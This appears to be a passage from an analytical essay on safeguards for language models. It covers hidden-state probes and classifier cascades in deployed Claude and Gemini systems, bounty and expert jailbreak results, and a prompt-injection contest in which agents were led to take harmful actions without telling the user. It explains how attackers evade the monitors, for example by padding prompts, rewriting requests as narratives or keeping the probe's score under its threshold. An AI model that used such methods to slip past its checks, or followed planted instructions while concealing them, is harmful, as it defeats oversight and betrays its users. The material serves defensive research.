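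The analogy is weaker for source labels. StruQ and Meta SecAlign use a few tokens to mark where the data begins. Attackers beat StruQ largely by imitating more trusted text, which would not change a label attached to each token. The label would also stay on a dormant instruction in the conversation history, which might help against delayed attacks. In the designers' tests of Heads of Security, attackers trained by reinforcement learning did far worse against the gates than against SecAlign, so the gates may not fail in the same way.

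ASTRA is the most relevant of these attacks for labels that act on attention. It succeeded by making planted text attract more attention, which the rings and the learned gates try to prevent. Neither design team reports searching for tokens that would do this to its own defence, and it is unclear whether a few dozen would be enough. The weights of the protected models are public, so an outside group with enough computing power could find out.

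## Evidence from deployed systems that read the model's internal states

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described probes that read the hidden states of their commercial models and help determine what to block. As of early December 2026, no AI laboratory has disclosed a safety bit or a safety-gated adapter in a released model. A released model could still contain a gate that nobody outside the company knows about, because companies don't always disclose their models' architectures. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, lists that model's architecture as undisclosed.

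When one of these probes fires, other software stops the answer or passes the request to another model. The probes are filters, not part of the forward computation, so experience with them is evidence about detectors and only very indirect evidence about built-in refusal components.

### A probe on Claude's answers

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's hidden states throughout the exchange, including at each new token of the answer. If its score passes a threshold, the software calls a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the text. The system then combines the two logits,

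z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier,

and stops the exchange if the result is too high. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is −0.7. With a final threshold of zero, the exchange would continue.

The probe has to judge unfinished answers, but each training exchange has only one label, for the whole of it. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one goes on to something dangerous. An ordinary loss would train the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The designers instead weight the loss at each token by

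w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the smoothed logit at token t, the sum runs over all tokens and τ is 1. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage gets over 99.9% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the most suspicious token, which heavily penalises even a brief false alarm.

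Reading hidden states takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Nearly all the system's compute goes to the second classifier, which processes only about 5.5% of traffic.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system for a month in shadow mode, which normally means that it scores real conversations without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of requests, some of which were presumably harmful. The probe escalated about 110 requests for every one that the full system flagged, so it would have been unusable on its own at that threshold. The 0.05% can't be compared with refusal rates on XSTest, because few real requests are borderline. False alarms probably affect mostly scientists, since in separate tests the probe flagged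 harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

If an attacker keeps the probe's score below the first threshold, the second classifier never runs. The system therefore misses at least as many attacks as the probe does at that threshold, which is a good reason to set the threshold low.

The best evidence for reading hidden states in addition to text comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The researchers set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 then did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and combining the two worked better than combining two text classifiers. The text classifiers' scores also agreed more with each other than with the probe's, so the probe seems to pick up different signals. The researchers tuned the weights for combining scores on the test data, but equal weights did nearly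 as well. Because the attacks were static, the test doesn't show how well the detectors hold up against attackers who adapt to them.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic also paid people to attack the complete system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The attackers had eight target questions about weapons. To count as a high-risk vulnerability, a single method had to get answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers found one such vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours, and it took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

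The table compares this system with three earlier ones, none of which used a probe. Cost is relative to the first system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
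| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The probe clearly saves money, but the table doesn't show that it makes the system more robust. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unsurprising. Even at the first system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between campaigns. Refusals on real traffic rose slightly compared with the two preceding systems. The paper emphasises a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38%, published for the original system in 2025, but Anthropic's later version of that system refused only 0.073%.

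Bounty programme participants are not necessarily the strongest attackers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper doesn't report whether they also tried the version with the probe. The researchers also learned that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, which a test of the probe alone would not reveal.

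*Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that future work could feed the classifiers' signals directly into the model's choice of words, which would bring the system closer to a gate.

### Probes on Gemini's input

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in Gemini. The probes in the paper are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read hidden states from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only the input, so they classify a request before the model answers it. If the score is too high, the software can run a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing. The paper doesn't specify what this mitigation is in the deployed product.

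The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a probe that averages its score over all of them can easily miss a short harmful request. This is the weakness that let harmless padding defeat Bosco and Srinivasan's detector. The chosen probe instead takes a weighted average over every window of ten successive tokens and uses the highest result:

s = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ),

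where vⱼ is the harm score of token j, αⱼ is its learned weight, and the sums run over the ten tokens that end at position t.

Harmless padding can't dilute the highest-scoring window, but a long prompt has more windows that could trigger a false alarm. One of the other designs caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The table compares the error rates, in percent, of the chosen probe, a plain averaging probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text classifier.

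| Test | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| False alarms, very long coding prompts | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
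| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as narratives | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The chosen probe fixed the problem with long prompts, even though its training data contained none. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. But it missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as narratives, with only one attempt per request. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

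They also tested a cascade like Anthropic's, except that the probe can flag a prompt by itself if its score is very high, and only uncertain prompts go to Flash. The cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a slightly lower overall error, though the margins of error overlap. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary prompts much more heavily than missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. If the probe acted alone, a 0.7% false-alarm rate would still affect 7 in every 1,000 coding requests.

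The published results come from test sets rather than live traffic, so they can't show how often Gemini's users trigger the probes or how often attackers get past them.

### When a weaker model takes over

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a similar design for cybersecurity. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, and their combined output determines whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

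Among deployed systems, this comes closest to the research gates that switch to a second network. The probe still doesn't change what Fable computes, since Opus is a complete model that processes the request separately. A false alarm inconveniences users less than a refusal would. But an attacker who sets off the detector can still get any harmful help that Opus would give, so the attack success rate when the detector fires isn't necessarily zero.

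The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on a benchmark in which a model builds exploits for known flaws in a browser engine. Flagging took an average of 27 turns, which could matter if an attacker gets something useful before then. The benchmark also doesn't disguise the task.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus, so up to 5% may have involved at least one. This is far above the 0.05% of requests the earlier system flagged, although a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more topics. Anthropic also deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

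Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a retrained classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

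The safeguards failed to block behaviour they were supposed to block. Anthropic plays down the bypass because several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, which is a fair point about the harm done. The 99% figure measures only one known technique. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

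People also disagree about what counts as breaking such a system. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of Fable 5 giving useful information on sensitive topics. Anthropic replied that a jailbreak of the safety systems would require bypassing the core safeguards and getting meaningful help, and that the post didn't demonstrate one. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic is applying it to its own product and has an obvious interest in the outcome.

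Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, describes the same two-stage design, with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less severe ones. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's published draft scale, which rates jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easily others could obtain them. The card calls breaking the safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible.

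Fable's record doesn't show how much its probe contributes. Anthropic also relies on safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. It can close the accounts of repeat attackers, and it can repair a weakness within weeks, as it did in June. These measures improve security, but any of them could be the reason an attack fails. To measure what the probe adds, Anthropic would have to run the same adaptive attack with the probe on and with it off.

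### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though its experts now need more time to find them in some systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in that time between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for requests about biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours.

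*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reports a more recent case, in which the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That figure can't be used to extend the earlier trend, because the topic was different and the article doesn't describe the method as universal.

Attackers may not need to spend those hours themselves, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

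None of these findings distinguishes safeguards that read hidden states from those that read text. OpenAI's system, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes it, begins with a fast topic classifier, so the six hours may have nothing to do with probes. The institute's results mainly show that commercial safeguards as a whole have become harder to break, though experts still break them.

### A public contest on prompt injection

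Probes for weapons and cyberattacks check for harmful requests from users, but in a prompt injection the harmful instructions come from outside material, such as an email or a file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of commercial and open-weight models on this problem. It reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with the attacker controlling one piece of outside material. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final message.

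Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. As with other repeated attacks, a low success rate per attempt can still lead to successes in many scenarios. In about 12,000 attempts, people broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The researchers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. The table shows the percentage that worked on six of the models. Kimi K2 faced slightly fewer attacks because it can't process images.

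| Model | Weights | Attacks that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16 |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Open | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45 |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53 |

The open-weight models, including Meta SecAlign, were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models. But two closed models from Google and Amazon did about as badly as the open ones, so keeping the weights secret is clearly not enough to protect a model. The selected attacks came mostly from attacks on the weaker models, and each model faced some that had already worked on it, which widens the gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so both problems affected its result less, and it did much better than its predecessor.

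Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks selected from those that worked against Qwen3 succeeded against Opus. This is another reason not to judge a strong defence by attacks developed on weaker models.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action to target. That may be right for typical attackers, but the rates include everyone's failed attempts, and a skilled attacker could do much better. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning for most models. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper, though participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

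Neither Claude's low rate nor Gemini's high rate in the contest can be attributed to probes. The published probes for both are designed to detect dangerous requests, and many planted instructions were for ordinary actions, such as marking an email as read. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to how each company trains its models. They leave open whether a probe could detect that an agent is carrying out a planted instruction when its final message looks normal.
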